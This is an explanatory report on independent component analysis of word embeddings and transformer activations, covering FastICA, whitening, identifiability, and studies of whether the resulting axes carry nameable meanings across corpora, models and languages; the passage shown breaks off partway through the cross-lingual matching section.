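# Independent component analysis of word embeddings and transformer activations

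## What does independent component analysis do to a set of vectors?

Independent component analysis (ICA) is a statistical method that finds new axes for a set of vectors, chosen so that the coordinates along them are as independent as possible. A vector's position on one axis then gives little or no information about its position on the others. Engineers developed ICA for signals. Given recordings from several microphones in a room where several people talk at once, it can recover the separate voices without knowing where the speakers or microphones stood. The textbook *Independent Component Analysis* (Hyvärinen, Karhunen and Oja, 2001) dates the method to neural-network modelling in the early 1980s and its wider use to the faster algorithms of the mid-1990s, after which researchers applied it to brain recordings, images and financial series. This report covers its use on the vectors that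 represent words inside language models and their simpler predecessors.

### Embeddings, activations and the residual stream

A static word embedding assigns each word one vector, regardless of the sentence it appears in. Word2vec, GloVe and fastText compute these vectors from large bodies of text, and words that occur in similar contexts end up close together. Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023), in *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*, trained 300-dimensional vectors on an English corpus of 17 million words with word2vec's skip-gram method. Skip-gram adjusts the vectors until the dot product between one word's vector and another's predicts whether the two words occur near each other. A dot product depends only on the vectors' lengths and the angle between them, so rotating all the vectors together changes their coordinates without changing any prediction. Training therefore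 gives no particular reason for any single coordinate to have a meaning. People who inspect single coordinates rarely find a theme in them, and many earlier studies had tried to produce one by retraining or post-processing the vectors.

Current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes a vector for each token through a stack of layers. Each layer has a self-attention module, which brings in information from other tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models*, describe the MLP as two matrices with a non-linear function between them. The first matrix widens the vector, often to four times its length, and the second returns it to its original length. An activation is the vector that the model computes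 at one layer for one token in its context. The word "bank" has one static embedding but a different activation in every sentence. In BERT-base, an early transformer, each activation is a list of 768 numbers.

Most of the transformer studies take their activations from the residual stream, the running vector for each token to which every layer adds its output. Because layers take their input from the stream and add their output to it through weight matrices, one could rotate the whole stream, adjust the matrices to compensate, and have a model that computes the same thing, apart from some details of how the layers normalise their input. The same argument applies to word2vec. However, the coordinates of a trained model are not fully interchangeable. Liu and Han (2026), in *ICA Lens*, point to earlier findings that a few dimensions hold systematically outsized values. Such a dimension can disturb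 a statistical method even if it has no identifiable meaning.

### The model X = SA

Suppose that there are n words or tokens, each with a vector of d numbers. Stack the vectors as the rows of a matrix X, with n rows and d columns. ICA assumes that

X = SA,

where S is another n-by-d matrix and A is an invertible d-by-d matrix, the mixing matrix. Miettinen (2015), in the lecture slides *Independent Component Analysis*, writes the model in this row form; signal-processing texts usually turn it on its side and write x = As. Each column of S holds the scores of all the words on one component, and each row of A is a direction in the original space. Written out for a single word, the model is

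x = s₁a₁ + s₂a₂ + … + s_d a_d.

Each word's vector is a weighted sum of the same d directions, with weights that differ from word to word. In the room with the microphones, the a's correspond to how strongly each voice reaches each microphone and the s's to the voices. ICA must estimate both S and A from X alone. Without a further assumption, X doesn't determine them, because any invertible matrix A gives some S that reproduces the data exactly.

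ICA also assumes that the columns of S are statistically independent. Two variables are independent when their joint probability density is the product of their separate densities, p(y₁, y₂) = p₁(y₁)p₂(y₂). Independence is a stronger condition than zero correlation, and ICA depends on the difference. In the tutorial *Independent Component Analysis*, Hyvärinen and Oja (2000) give the example of a pair of variables that takes the values (0, 1), (0, −1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0), each with probability ¼. Their correlation is zero, but they are not independent, because if the first is 1, the second must be 0. Their squares also show the dependence. The average of y₁²y₂² is 0, but if the variables were independent, it would equal the product of the averages of y₁² and y₂², which is ½ × ½ = ¼.

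### Centring and whitening

The computation has three steps. The first is to centre the data by subtracting the average vector from every row, so that each column has mean zero.

The second is whitening: a linear rescaling after which all coordinates are uncorrelated and have variance 1. Let C = XᵀX/n be the covariance matrix of the centred data, and write it as C = EDEᵀ, where the columns of E are its eigenvectors and the diagonal matrix D holds its eigenvalues. The eigenvectors are the axes of principal component analysis (PCA), the standard method for finding uncorrelated axes ordered by how much of the data's variance each one captures, and the eigenvalues are those variances. The whitened data are

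Z = XED^(−1/2)Eᵀ.

Whitening rotates the data onto the principal axes, divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, and rotates the data back. Some programs skip the last rotation, which makes no difference to what follows. The result satisfies ZᵀZ/n = I, the identity matrix. Users often drop the axes with the smallest eigenvalues at this step. Hyvärinen and Oja recommend this to reduce noise, since whitening would otherwise scale up directions in which the data hardly vary until they had as much variance as any other.

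Whitening throws away exactly the information that PCA uses. PCA ranks directions by variance, and in Z every direction has variance 1. Moreover, if R is any orthogonal matrix, that is, a rotation with or without a reflection, then the rotated data Y = ZR satisfy

YᵀY/n = Rᵀ(ZᵀZ/n)R = RᵀR = I,

so they are just as white as before. Means, variances and correlations are the same for every choice of R, and so, as Yamagiwa and colleagues note, are all the inner products between words. Any measure of similarity that relies on inner products of the whitened vectors gives identical results before and after the rotation.

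Whitening reduces the remaining problem to finding a rotation. If the sources in S are uncorrelated with variance 1, then the matrix Ã that mixes them into Z must be orthogonal, because I = ZᵀZ/n = Ãᵀ(SᵀS/n)Ã = ÃᵀÃ. For vectors with 300 dimensions, A has 90,000 free entries, while an orthogonal matrix has 300 × 299/2 = 44,850 degrees of freedom. This is why Hyvärinen and colleagues say that whitening is half of ICA.

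The same tutorial illustrates the remaining half with two independent sources, each spread evenly over the same interval, so that a scatterplot of the pair fills a square. Mixing them into x₁ = 2s₁ + 3s₂ and x₂ = 2s₁ + s₂ turns the square into a slanted parallelogram. Whitening turns the parallelogram back into a square, but one rotated by an unknown angle, and the third step is to find that angle.

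### Choosing the rotation

Since averages of products of two coordinates cannot separate one rotation from another, ICA uses higher powers. For a variable y with mean 0 and variance 1, two of them have names:

- Skewness is E(y³), where E stands for the average. It measures lopsidedness and is zero for any symmetric distribution.
- Excess kurtosis is E(y⁴) − 3. It is zero for a Gaussian (the bell curve), positive when most values lie near zero and a few are extreme, and negative for flat distributions such as the evenly spread sources above.

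Skewness and excess kurtosis are large for an axis that singles out a few words. If an axis takes one value for 1 word in 100 and another value for the remaining 99, its skewness is about 9.8 and its excess kurtosis is about 95. Liu and Han apply ICA to language models because they expect a direction that responds only to certain tokens to look less Gaussian than a direction picked at random.

Non-Gaussian axes should also be the independent ones because of the central limit theorem, by which sums of independent variables tend towards a Gaussian distribution. A mixture of sources is therefore usually closer to Gaussian than the sources themselves. As an axis rotates through the whitened data, the distribution of coordinates along it should be least Gaussian when the axis lines up with a single source.

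With two sources the claim is easy to check. Let s₁ and s₂ be independent, with mean 0, variance 1 and excess kurtosis κ₁ and κ₂. The coordinate along an axis at angle θ to the first source is y = cos θ·s₁ + sin θ·s₂, and its variance is cos²θ + sin²θ = 1 at every angle. Raise y to the fourth power and take the average. The terms that contain s₁ or s₂ to the first power vanish, because the sources are independent and have mean zero. This leaves

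E(y⁴) = cos⁴θ·E(s₁⁴) + 6cos²θ sin²θ + sin⁴θ·E(s₂⁴).

Subtract 3, written as 3(cos²θ + sin²θ)², and the middle term cancels:

excess kurtosis of y = cos⁴θ·κ₁ + sin⁴θ·κ₂.

For two sources that both have an excess kurtosis of 6, the values are these:

| Angle to the first source | Excess kurtosis along the axis |
|---|---|
| 0° (first source) | 6 |
| 15° | 5.25 |
| 30° | 3.75 |
| 45° | 3 |
| 60° | 3.75 |
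| 90° (second source) | 6 |

The maxima lie on the sources and the minimum lies halfway between them. The maxima stay on the sources even if one source is more heavy-tailed than the other. With κ₁ = 6 and κ₂ = 1, the value falls from 6 at the first source to about 0.86, then rises to a lower peak of 1 at the second. If the sources have negative kurtosis, like those of the square, they lie at the peaks of the absolute value instead.

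The dilution is much greater in many dimensions. An axis that mixes 300 such sources equally has an excess kurtosis of 6/300 = 0.02, and a plot of the coordinates along it would be hard to tell from a bell curve. A set of vectors can therefore have many strongly non-Gaussian axes, none of which are visible in its raw coordinates.

### The FastICA algorithm

Kurtosis makes the derivation simple, but it is a poor guide with real data because it depends so heavily on a few extreme values. In a sample of 10,000 words, one word that lies 10 standard deviations out contributes 10⁴/10,000 = 1 to the fourth moment all by itself. Most of the studies on word vectors and activations therefore use FastICA, the algorithm of Hyvärinen and Oja, with a gentler measure. Its theoretical basis is negentropy: the entropy of a Gaussian minus the entropy of the variable in question, at equal variance. Since the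 Gaussian has the highest entropy of all distributions with a given variance, negentropy is never negative and is zero only for a Gaussian. It is hard to estimate from a sample, so FastICA maximises an approximation. For a whitened vector z and an axis w of length 1, the objective is

J(w) = (E(G(wᵀz)) − E(G(ν)))², with G(u) = log cosh u,

where ν is a standard Gaussian variable. The function G, which the literature calls a contrast function, grows like u²/2 near zero and like |u| further out. The word at 10 standard deviations adds less than 0.001 to the average of G.

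The average of log cosh is about 0.375 for a Gaussian. It is 0.434 for a very flat variable that is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and 0.093 for a heavy-tailed one that is 0 in 99 cases out of 100 and otherwise +10 or −10. The objective squares the difference from the Gaussian average, so both flat and heavy-tailed distributions count as non-Gaussian.

To find one component, FastICA proceeds as follows:

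1. Start from a random axis w of length 1.
2. Compute w⁺ = E(z·g(wᵀz)) − E(g′(wᵀz))·w, where g is the derivative of G, here tanh, and g′ is the derivative of g.
3. Divide w⁺ by its length and take the result as the new w.
4. Go back to step 2 until the old and the new w lie along the same line.

The first term in step 2 is an average of all the word vectors, each weighted by the tanh of its current score along w. The weight therefore never exceeds 1 in size, even for words with extreme scores. The second term comes from Newton's method, which solves an equation by using its slope as well as its value. Here the equation is the condition that E(z·g(wᵀz)) must be a multiple of w at an optimum. Newton's method would normally require inverting a large matrix at each step. For whitened data, Hyvärinen and Oja replace that matrix with a multiple of the identity, so the inversion becomes division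 by a single number. The method also has no step size to tune.

The speed of convergence is easiest to see with kurtosis in place of log cosh, which makes g(u) = u³. For the two equally heavy-tailed sources above, each update then cubes the tangent of the angle between w and the nearer source. An axis that starts 30 degrees away is 10.9 degrees away after one step and 0.4 degrees after two. Only an axis that starts at exactly 45 degrees would get no closer. Hyvärinen and Oja state that convergence is cubic, or at least quadratic, for other contrast functions too, provided that the data follow the ICA model. However, Liu and Han found that a plain FastICA run often fails to converge on language model activations.

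To find all the components, one runs the update for d axes and stacks them as the rows of a matrix W. Left alone, several rows could drift to the same peak, so the algorithm keeps them perpendicular, which in whitened space is the same as keeping their scores uncorrelated. One way is to find the axes one at a time and to subtract from each new axis its projections on those already found. The other treats all rows alike: after each update, replace W by

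(WWᵀ)^(−1/2)W,

which makes the rows perpendicular and of length 1 in a single operation. When the iteration has settled, the scores are S = ZWᵀ. Liu and Han use this second, parallel form.

This search for odd-shaped axes is directly related to independence. The usual measure of dependence among several variables is their mutual information, which is zero only if they are fully independent. Hyvärinen and Oja show that for uncorrelated scores of variance 1, it equals a constant minus the sum of the components' negentropies. Maximizing the total non-Gaussianity of the scores therefore makes them as independent as a rotation can, though their mutual information may still be well above zero. FastICA returns axes for any data set, including one that no independent sources produced. In that case, as the same tutorial explains, the axes are just the directions in which the data look least Gaussian.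 Statisticians called the search for such directions projection pursuit before ICA existed. Interesting-looking ICA axes in an embedding are therefore not evidence by themselves that the model X = SA holds.

### What the data determine

If the model does hold, the data determine the components almost completely. *A New Concept for Separability Problems in Blind Source Separation* credits Comon with the proof, in 1994, that the mixing matrix can be recovered except for permutation and scaling. Comon's own paper, Comon (1994), *Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?*, presents ICA as an extension of PCA, which imposes independence only up to the second order. Three things remain open:

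- *Scale.* Doubling a column of S and halving the matching row of A leaves X unchanged. The convention is to give every component variance 1.
- *Sign.* Multiplying both by −1 leaves X unchanged as well, so nothing in the mathematics makes one end of an axis the positive end.
- *Order.* The components come in no particular order. PCA has a natural first axis, the one with the most variance, but after whitening all of ICA's axes have the same variance.

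Researchers choose the sign and order of the components by convention. Yamagiwa and colleagues flip each axis so that its skewness is positive, which puts the long tail of extreme words at the positive end, and sort the axes from most to least skewed. In their lists, the number in "Component 16" is therefore a rank by skewness, but other studies may number components by a different rule.

Each component also has a writing direction and a reading direction, which are easy to confuse. In the parallelogram example, raising s₁ by one unit moves a data point by (2, 2). This is the writing direction of the first source, a row of A in the notation X = SA. The reading direction is (−0.25, 0.75), because s₁ is computed from a data point as −0.25x₁ + 0.75x₂. It is perpendicular to (3, 1), the writing direction of the other source, so changing that source doesn't affect s₁. The two directions of a component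 coincide in whitened space but generally differ in the original space. A researcher needs the reading direction to detect a component and the writing direction to change it inside a model.

ICA cannot separate two or more Gaussian sources from one another. The joint density of two independent Gaussians with variance 1 depends only on the distance from the centre, so their scatterplot is a round blob that looks the same after any rotation. The kurtosis formula is also zero at every angle when κ₁ = κ₂ = 0, so there is no peak to find. A single Gaussian source is not a problem, because its direction is determined once the others are found. Wang and Seigal (2024), in *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis*, give the general condition that the mixing can be recovered uniquely if and only if at most one source is Gaussian. With 20 Gaussian sources among 300, FastICA would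 still return 300 axes, but 20 of them would be chosen arbitrarily within the subspace spanned by the Gaussian sources. De Lathauwer, De Moor and Vandewalle, in *An introduction to independent component analysis*, describe the gain over PCA as the removal of a rotational invariance, but this invariance remains wherever the data are Gaussian.

Wang and Seigal's condition also requires that there be no more sources than observed dimensions. Ordinary ICA cannot return more components than dimensions, because the axes it finds in whitened data are perpendicular, and a space of d dimensions has room for only d perpendicular axes. Yamagiwa and colleagues list this as a limitation of their study, because a 300-dimensional embedding yields at most 300 axes for a vocabulary of tens of thousands of words. Wang and Seigal study the overcomplete case, where the sources outnumber the dimensions, and characterise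 when the mixing directions are still identifiable. Even if those directions are known, no matrix can recover a data point's scores, because there are fewer equations than unknowns.

### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

The limit matters for language models because many researchers believe that these models represent more features than they have dimensions, a hypothesis called superposition. A space of 768 dimensions has at most 768 mutually perpendicular directions, but it has a very large number of *nearly* perpendicular ones. A model can assign a feature to each of these with little interference, as long as only a few features are active at once. If a model does this on a large scale, no set of 768 axes can give each feature its own axis.

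A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained to get around the limit. Its encoder turns an activation into a list of numbers, usually many times longer than the activation, and its decoder rebuilds the activation by multiplying each number by its own learned direction and adding the results. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and keeps all but a few of the numbers at zero for any given token. Each entry in the list, together with the encoder weights that compute it and the decoder direction it multiplies, is an SAE feature. The set of directions is called the dictionary, and it is overcomplete because it holds more directions than the space has dimensions. Liu and Han describe SAEs as the standard tool for finding interpretable directions in language models, but an expensive one, since each layer of each model needs its own dictionary and training run. ICA needs no such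 dictionary. Its components come from a whitening matrix and a rotation, and they never outnumber the activation's coordinates.

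## Do the axes found in word embeddings have meanings people can name?

Honkela, Hyvärinen and Väyrynen (2010) applied ICA to counts of neighboring words in *WordICA*, before word2vec existed. Their small experiment used 4.9 million words of e-mail from the Connectionists mailing list. For each of 100 words, most of them common, they counted how often each of the corpus's 2,000 most frequent words came immediately after it. They then took the logarithm of each count plus one to keep the most common words from dominating, reduced each word's 2,000 numbers to 10 with PCA, and rotated the result with FastICA.

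Honkela and colleagues used only 10 components and 100 words, so they could read the results by hand. Singular nouns such as "model", "network" and "problem" scored high on component 3, and their plurals scored high on components 3 and 5. "Psychology", "neuroscience" and "science" scored high on components 3 and 4. The top words of component 4 also included "university" and "engineering". Component 10 grouped modal verbs such as "will", "can" and "may", although the data contained no grammatical labels. Other components were mixtures. The top words of component 1 included "or", "and", "is", "have" and "use", and component 9 put possessive pronouns together with "learning", "research" and "processing". Honkela and colleagues attribute some of this mixing to the small number of components.

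### Matching components to parts of speech

In a larger experiment, Honkela and colleagues analysed 10,000 of the most frequent words in 22 million words of Project Gutenberg books. They counted how often each of the 1,000 most common words occurred before and, separately, after each analysed word. They compared the resulting features with 58 grammatical categories from the Brown corpus, a collection of American English tagged by part of speech. They also compared ICA with singular value decomposition (SVD), the factorisation behind latent semantic analysis. On centred data SVD finds the same axes as PCA, so the ICA and SVD features contained the same information and differed only by a rotation.

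The comparison works on two categories and two features at a time. Let x and y be a word's scores on the two features. The word then contributes

- |x| − |y| if it belongs only to the first category,
- |y| − |x| if it belongs only to the second,
- √(x² + y²) if it belongs to both,
- −√(x² + y²) if it belongs to neither.

The average over all words is high when the words in each category spread along their own axis and all other words stay near the origin. Honkela and colleagues chose the best pair of features for every pair of categories and averaged the results. ICA scored higher than SVD at every number of features they plotted. With 60 features, the best ICA pair for adjectives and uninflected verbs lined up with the two categories more clearly than the best SVD pair did.

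This measure favours sparse features, and therefore ICA, even when the features don't match grammatical categories. For most pairs of categories, most words belong to neither, so the penalty in the last line has a large effect on the average. Two Gaussian features with variance 1 incur an average penalty of about 1.25 per word. Two independent features that are 0 in 99 cases out of 100 and otherwise +10 or −10 have the same variance but incur a penalty of only 0.20, even if their large values fall on random words. Scoring both methods again with shuffled category labels would show how much of ICA's lead comes from sparsity alone, but Honkela and colleagues report only the comparison with SVD. The hand-read components are better evidence that the axes correspond to categories, though there were only 10.

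### Labelling 512 components

Musil and Mareček (2022), in *Independent Components of Word Embeddings Represent Semantic Features*, used embeddings instead of counts and labelled a full set of components. They trained 512-dimensional word2vec vectors on the One Billion Word Benchmark, mostly news articles, and ran FastICA on them. For each end of each component, a hired annotator read two lists of words: the 50 with the most extreme scores, and those that scored more extremely on that component than on any other.

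The annotator found a meaning at only one end of 378 components, at both ends of 15, and at neither end of the remaining 119, so about 77% of the components had a meaning a person could name. Among the 378 components with a meaning at one end, 35 concerned sports, 28 numbers, 26 countries and 13 individual US states, which matches the topics of a news corpus. On a typical component, most words lie near zero and a small group lies far out on one side, so such a component is closer to a yes-or-no property than to a scale between two opposites.

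Because FastICA starts from random axes, Musil and Mareček ran it twice on the same vectors and correlated the two sets of components. Components that the annotator could interpret usually had a close counterpart in the other run, while the others generally did not. They conclude that the uninterpretable components are noise. A nearly Gaussian part of the space would produce this instability, since ICA's choice of axes there is arbitrary.

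However, a component can be real without being easy to name. The annotator could not interpret one component, and only a search of the training corpus showed that its words were associated with one author's blog posts. Other components have obvious names that have little to do with meaning. The top words of one are "Copperfield", "Beckham", "Letterman" and "Goliath", which all occur with "David" in the news.

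The corpus also affects which distinctions have their own axis. In the news embeddings, one component groups words for people, with "man", "woman" and "businesswoman" at the same end. In embeddings trained on Wikipedia, a component has "headmistress", "abbess" and "suffragist" at one end and male first names at the other.

Whether people can name the axes' meanings also depends on the model that produced the vectors. Musil and Mareček averaged BERT's activations over all occurrences of each word piece, and then over the pieces of each word, to get one vector per word. Most of the components ICA found in these vectors grouped words that shared a piece, often a short one with no meaning of its own, so these components reflected how BERT splits words. Musil and Mareček suggest that word2vec's space may be better arranged to represent meaning, but say that this needs further experiments.

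### Words as combinations of components

If components act as features, it should be possible to combine them. Musil and Mareček do this by flipping each component so that its meaningful end is positive, then finding the words with the highest product of scores on two components. Multiplying favors words that score high on both, since scores of 5 and 5 give 25 while 10 and 0 give 0, even though both pairs have the same sum. In embeddings trained on fiction, one component had "rumble", "roar" and "wail" near the top, and another had "cats", "predators" and "lions". The words with the highest products were "growl", "barking" and "purr". Combining the same sound component with one for doors gave "click", "clang" and "creak".

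Such a search always returns a list, even if no suitable word exists. When Musil and Mareček combined sports with countries in the news embeddings, Brazil and Formula 1 returned the circuit "Interlagos" and the drivers "Barrichello" and "Massa". China and Formula 1 returned "melamine", "Vettel", "Lap" and "Xian".

Yamagiwa and colleagues described words as combinations in their 300-dimensional word2vec vectors, trained on the English corpus text8. They named each axis after its highest-scoring word, in square brackets. Axis 16 is [dishes], with "meat" and "noodles" also near the top, axis 26 is [cars], and axis 34 is [italian]. Their best-known example is

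ferrari = [cars] + [italian].

The equation means that two of the 300 terms that sum to the centred vector for "ferrari", s₂₆a₂₆ and s₃₄a₃₄, stand out. Yamagiwa and colleagues scale each transformed vector to length 1 before reading the scores, so the squares of its 300 scores add up to 1. If all components contributed equally, each score would be about 0.06 in size. Scores of, say, 0.5 on [cars] and 0.4 on [italian] would account for 0.25 + 0.16 = 41% of the squared length, and the other 298 components for the remaining 59%. The equation therefore summarizes only the largest terms and doesn't contain enough information to rebuild the vector.

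They found the same pattern in "kurosawa", which combines [film] and [japanese], in "fellini" with [film] and [italian], and in "sushi" with [dishes] and [japanese]. No word scored high on both [dishes] and [cars]. To plot these combinations, they took the 20 words with the largest summed score for each of six pairs of axes, then kept the five from each pair whose second-largest score was highest. These 30 words show that such combinations exist, but they were chosen for having two large scores, so they are weak evidence of how the average word is composed.

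### The word intruder test

A person who looks for a theme in a list of words will often find one. The word intruder test guards against this by checking whether a judge can spot an unrelated word placed among an axis's top words. The word "hamster" is easy to spot among "windows", "microsoft", "linux", "unix" and "os". If the top words had nothing in common, the judge could only guess.

Musil and Mareček made lists of five words, combining the top four words at one end of a component with an intruder drawn from the top 10% of words on another component. Their 512 components gave 1,024 lists, one for each end. One annotator found the intruder in 475 of them (46%), compared with 369 (36%) for lists made from the original word2vec coordinates. Guessing would give 20%. If the annotator guessed whenever no theme was visible, about 33% of the ICA lists and 20% of the word2vec lists had a recognisable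 theme. Three annotators also took the test independently on the ICA lists, and all three found the intruder in 211 lists, compared with about 8 expected by chance.

The score of 46% is better than it looks, because half of the lists come from the end of a component where no theme is expected. The annotator who labelled the components found a meaning at 408 of the 1,024 ends. A judge who got all of those right and guessed on the rest would score 52%. In the version of the study published in 2024, Musil and Mareček also used the language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as judges, which avoids the need for people to read a thousand lists.

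Yamagiwa and colleagues replaced the judge with a formula. For each axis a, they take the top five words and draw an intruder at random from words that are in the lower half on that axis but in the top 10% on some other. They then compute

DistRatio = (1/d) Σₐ InterDist(a) / IntraDist(a),

where d is the number of axes, IntraDist(a) is the average distance between two of the top five words, and InterDist(a) is the average distance from those five to the intruder. A ratio of 1 means that the intruder is no further from the top words than they are from each other. The averages over 10 draws of intruders were as follows:

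| Method | DistRatio |
|---|---|
| ZCA | 1.04 |
| PCA | 1.13 |
| Varimax | 1.26 |
| ICA | 1.57 |

ZCA only whitens the data, keeping the axes close to the original coordinates. Varimax is an older rotation method. All four sets of vectors are rotations of the same whitened data, so the distance between any two words is the same in each. The methods differ only in which words rank at the top of an axis and which words can serve as intruders.

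DistRatio is only an indirect measure of whether a person could name an axis, and it also rises with the axis's top scores. Suppose five words share a score of t on one axis and are otherwise unrelated. In 300 whitened dimensions, the squared distance between two of them is about 598, and the squared distance to an intruder with a score near zero is about 598 + t². The ratio is then √(1 + t²/598). In a Gaussian sample of 30,000 words, the highest scores are around 4, which gives a ratio of 1.01, but a heavy-tailed axis with top scores of 20 gives 1.29. A table of random numbers with heavy-tailed columns would therefore also have a ratio above 1. Since ICA searches for axes that are far from Gaussian, some of its lead in DistRatio follows from its objective. The human test doesn't have this bias, and on that test ICA beat the original coordinates by 10 percentage points.

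### The words a label leaves out

A name such as [cars] is based on very few words. The data matrix of Yamagiwa and colleagues contained 30,000 different words, with frequent ones repeated in proportion to their use. Five top words on each of 300 axes include at most 1,500 of these, or 5%. Every other word also has a score on [cars], and many small scores can together make up much of the component's variance. Suppose that a component's name describes 100 words out of 100,000, and that these score 15 while the rest scatter around zero. Since the component has variance 1, the 100 words account for 100 × 15²/100,000 = 22.5% of its variance, and words that the name doesn't describe account for the other 77.5%.

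One way to find out whether the small scores matter is to delete them. For each word, Yamagiwa and colleagues kept the k scores that were largest in absolute value and set the rest to zero. The choice of components could differ from word to word. They then ran two standard tests:

- *Analogies.* Given three words of an analogy, such as a country, its capital and a second country, the fourth should be among the ten words closest to a sum and difference of the three vectors. They used 14 types of analogy and measured accuracy.
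- *Word similarity.* The cosine between two words' vectors should rank pairs of words as people rank them. They used six data sets and measured the rank correlation.

| Test | Scores kept (k) | ZCA | PCA | Varimax | ICA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analogies | 1 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| | 10 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.37 |
| | 100 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| | 300 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
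| Similarity | 1 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| | 10 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| | 100 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| | 300 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The values at k = 300 must be equal, because rotation does not change cosines. At k = 1, the cosine between two words is 1 or −1 if they share their dominant component and 0 otherwise, so the similarity test depends only on whether two words share that component and whether their signs on it match. With 10 ICA scores per word, the vectors keep 69% of the full accuracy on analogies and 80% of the full correlation on similarity.

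ICA's lead at k = 10 is large, but the set-up may favour it slightly, because Yamagiwa and colleagues chose the weighting for frequent words by trying several on these same tests with ICA vectors.

Results also vary widely between tasks. On analogies between common countries and their capitals, 10 ICA scores reach an accuracy of 0.90, compared with 0.97 for all 300. On past tenes they reach 0.17 compared with 0.40, and on turning adjectives into adverbs 0.02 compared with 0.13. Among the similarity tests, 10 scores come close to all 300 on WordSim-353 (0.66 against 0.71) but fall far short on SimVerb-3500, which consists of verbs (0.04 against 0.15). The few largest components of a word thus convey its country or topic much better than its grammatical form.

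In Honkela and colleagues' work, by contrast, grammatical categories stood out. They used only immediately neighbouring words as context, and they say that such contexts bring out syntax, while long contexts bring out topics. The text8 vectors came from a window of 10 words. This difference probably explains much of the contrast, though none of these studies varied the window while holding everything else fixed.

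### Is ICA better than an older rotation?

In *Rotated Word Vector Representations and their Interpretability*, Park, Bak and Oh (2017) made embedding axes readable by rotating them. They borrowed their methods from factor analysis, which psychologists use to group questionnaire items under a few underlying traits. They trained 300-dimensional skip-gram and GloVe vectors on Wikipedia. The top words of one original skip-gram axis were "householder", "asked", "indicted", "there" and "ethnic". After rotation, the top words of a typical axis were "twitter", "facebook", "youtube", "myspace" and "internet".

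They also scored the axes with a distance ratio like DistRatio, but used cosine distance and unwhitened vectors. The best orthogonal rotation raised the score from 1.258 to 1.596 for skip-gram and from 1.095 to 1.289 for GloVe. These scores are not comparable with the 1.57 for ICA on text8, because the corpus, distance measure and preprocessing were different, but they show that ICA is not necessary for finding axes with coherent top words.

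Varimax belongs to the family of rotations that Park and colleagues used. Each member minimises

f(Y) = (1 − κ) Σᵢ Σ_{j≠l} yᵢⱼ² yᵢₗ² + κ Σⱼ Σ_{i≠m} yᵢⱼ² yₘⱼ²,

where yᵢⱼ is the score of word i on axis j. The first sum is large when words have large scores on several axes at once, and the second when axes have large scores for many words. The constant κ sets the balance: quartimax uses κ = 0, and varimax κ = 1/n for n words.

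Yamagiwa and colleagues applied these rotations to the whitened matrix Z, so varimax and ICA started from the same data. On whitened data, the choice of κ makes no difference. The first sum equals Σᵢ(Σⱼyᵢⱼ²)² − Σᵢⱼyᵢⱼ⁴, and its first term is constant because rotation preserves the length of each word's vector. The second sum equals dn² − Σᵢⱼyᵢⱼ⁴ because every axis has variance 1. Minimising f therefore means maximising the sum of fourth powers, Σᵢⱼyᵢⱼ⁴, for any κ, which is why four members of the family all had a DistRatio of 1.26.

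Maximising fourth powers at fixed variance is the same as maximising total kurtosis, so for heavy-tailed components, varimax on whitened data is a form of ICA that uses kurtosis in place of FastICA's log cosh. The gap between 1.26 and 1.57 is then a difference between two versions of ICA. Yamagiwa and colleagues give no reason for it, but a plausible one is that kurtosis is sensitive to extreme values. On the component above, 100 words out of 100,000 score 15, which adds 100 × 15⁴/100,000 = 50.6 to its fourth moment. A single stray word with a score of 50 adds 62.5, so an axis aimed at that word has the higher kurtosis. If all the remaining scores are Gaussian, FastICA's objective is about 60 times larger for the axis with the 100 words. A rotation that favours single extreme words would often fill the other four places in a top-five list with words that have no common theme.

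The signs of the axes may also have contributed to the difference between ICA and varimax. Yamagiwa and colleagues flipped the ICA axes to positive skewness, so the top five words come from the meaningful end, but they describe no such step for the varimax axes. If the varimax axes kept arbitrary signs, about half of their word lists came from the wrong end. With arbitrary signs, the ICA axes would drop to a DistRatio of about 1.3 if their opposite ends scored near 1. But signs can't explain the whole difference, because varimax was also well behind ICA at k = 10 in the tests that keep k scores, which use absolute values.

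Yamagiwa and colleagues also ran those tests on unwhitened vectors, as Park and colleagues had done, using whichever member of the rotation family did best. With all 300 scores, accuracy on analogies was 0.62, compared with 0.54 for whitened vectors. With 10 scores, it was 0.13 for the original coordinates, 0.29 for the best older rotation and 0.41 for ICA. The corresponding correlations on similarity were 0.20, 0.34 and 0.39. The older rotations thus achieved 57% of ICA's gain over the original coordinates on analogies and 74% on similarity.

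## Are the same axes found across languages, models and images?

An axis that people can name in one set of English vectors may be specific to that corpus or training run. Researchers can test this by fitting ICA separately to vectors from other languages and models and checking whether the same axes appear. Yamagiwa and colleagues did this for seven languages, BERT and five image models, and concluded that the meanings of the axes are nearly universal.

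### Pairing the axes of seven languages

They used public 300-dimensional fastText vectors for English, Spanish, Russian, Arabic, Hindi, Chinese and Japanese. Each language's vectors were trained separately on texts in that language, so the coordinates of one language have no fixed relation to those of another. For each language they selected 50,000 words, starting with words from the MUSE bilingual dictionaries and then adding the most frequent remaining words. They then ran FastICA on each language alone and flipped axes where needed so that all had positive skewness.

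This produces seven sets of 300 axes in no common order. To pair the Spanish axes with the English ones, Yamagiwa and colleagues took these steps:

1. They collected translation pairs from the training part of the MUSE dictionaries. There were 11,965 pairs, covering 4,991 English and 10,154 Spanish words.
2. They correlated the scores on each English axis with the scores on each Spanish axis across these pairs. If English words that score high on one axis have translations that score high on a certain Spanish axis, the correlation between the two axes is high. This step gives 300 × 300 = 90,000 correlations.
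3. They paired the two axes with the highest correlation, set both aside, paired the two with the highest correlation among the rest, and so on.
4. They put the Spanish axes in the order of their English partners.

After repeating this for the other five languages, they averaged each English axis's six correlations and sorted the axes from best to worst matched.

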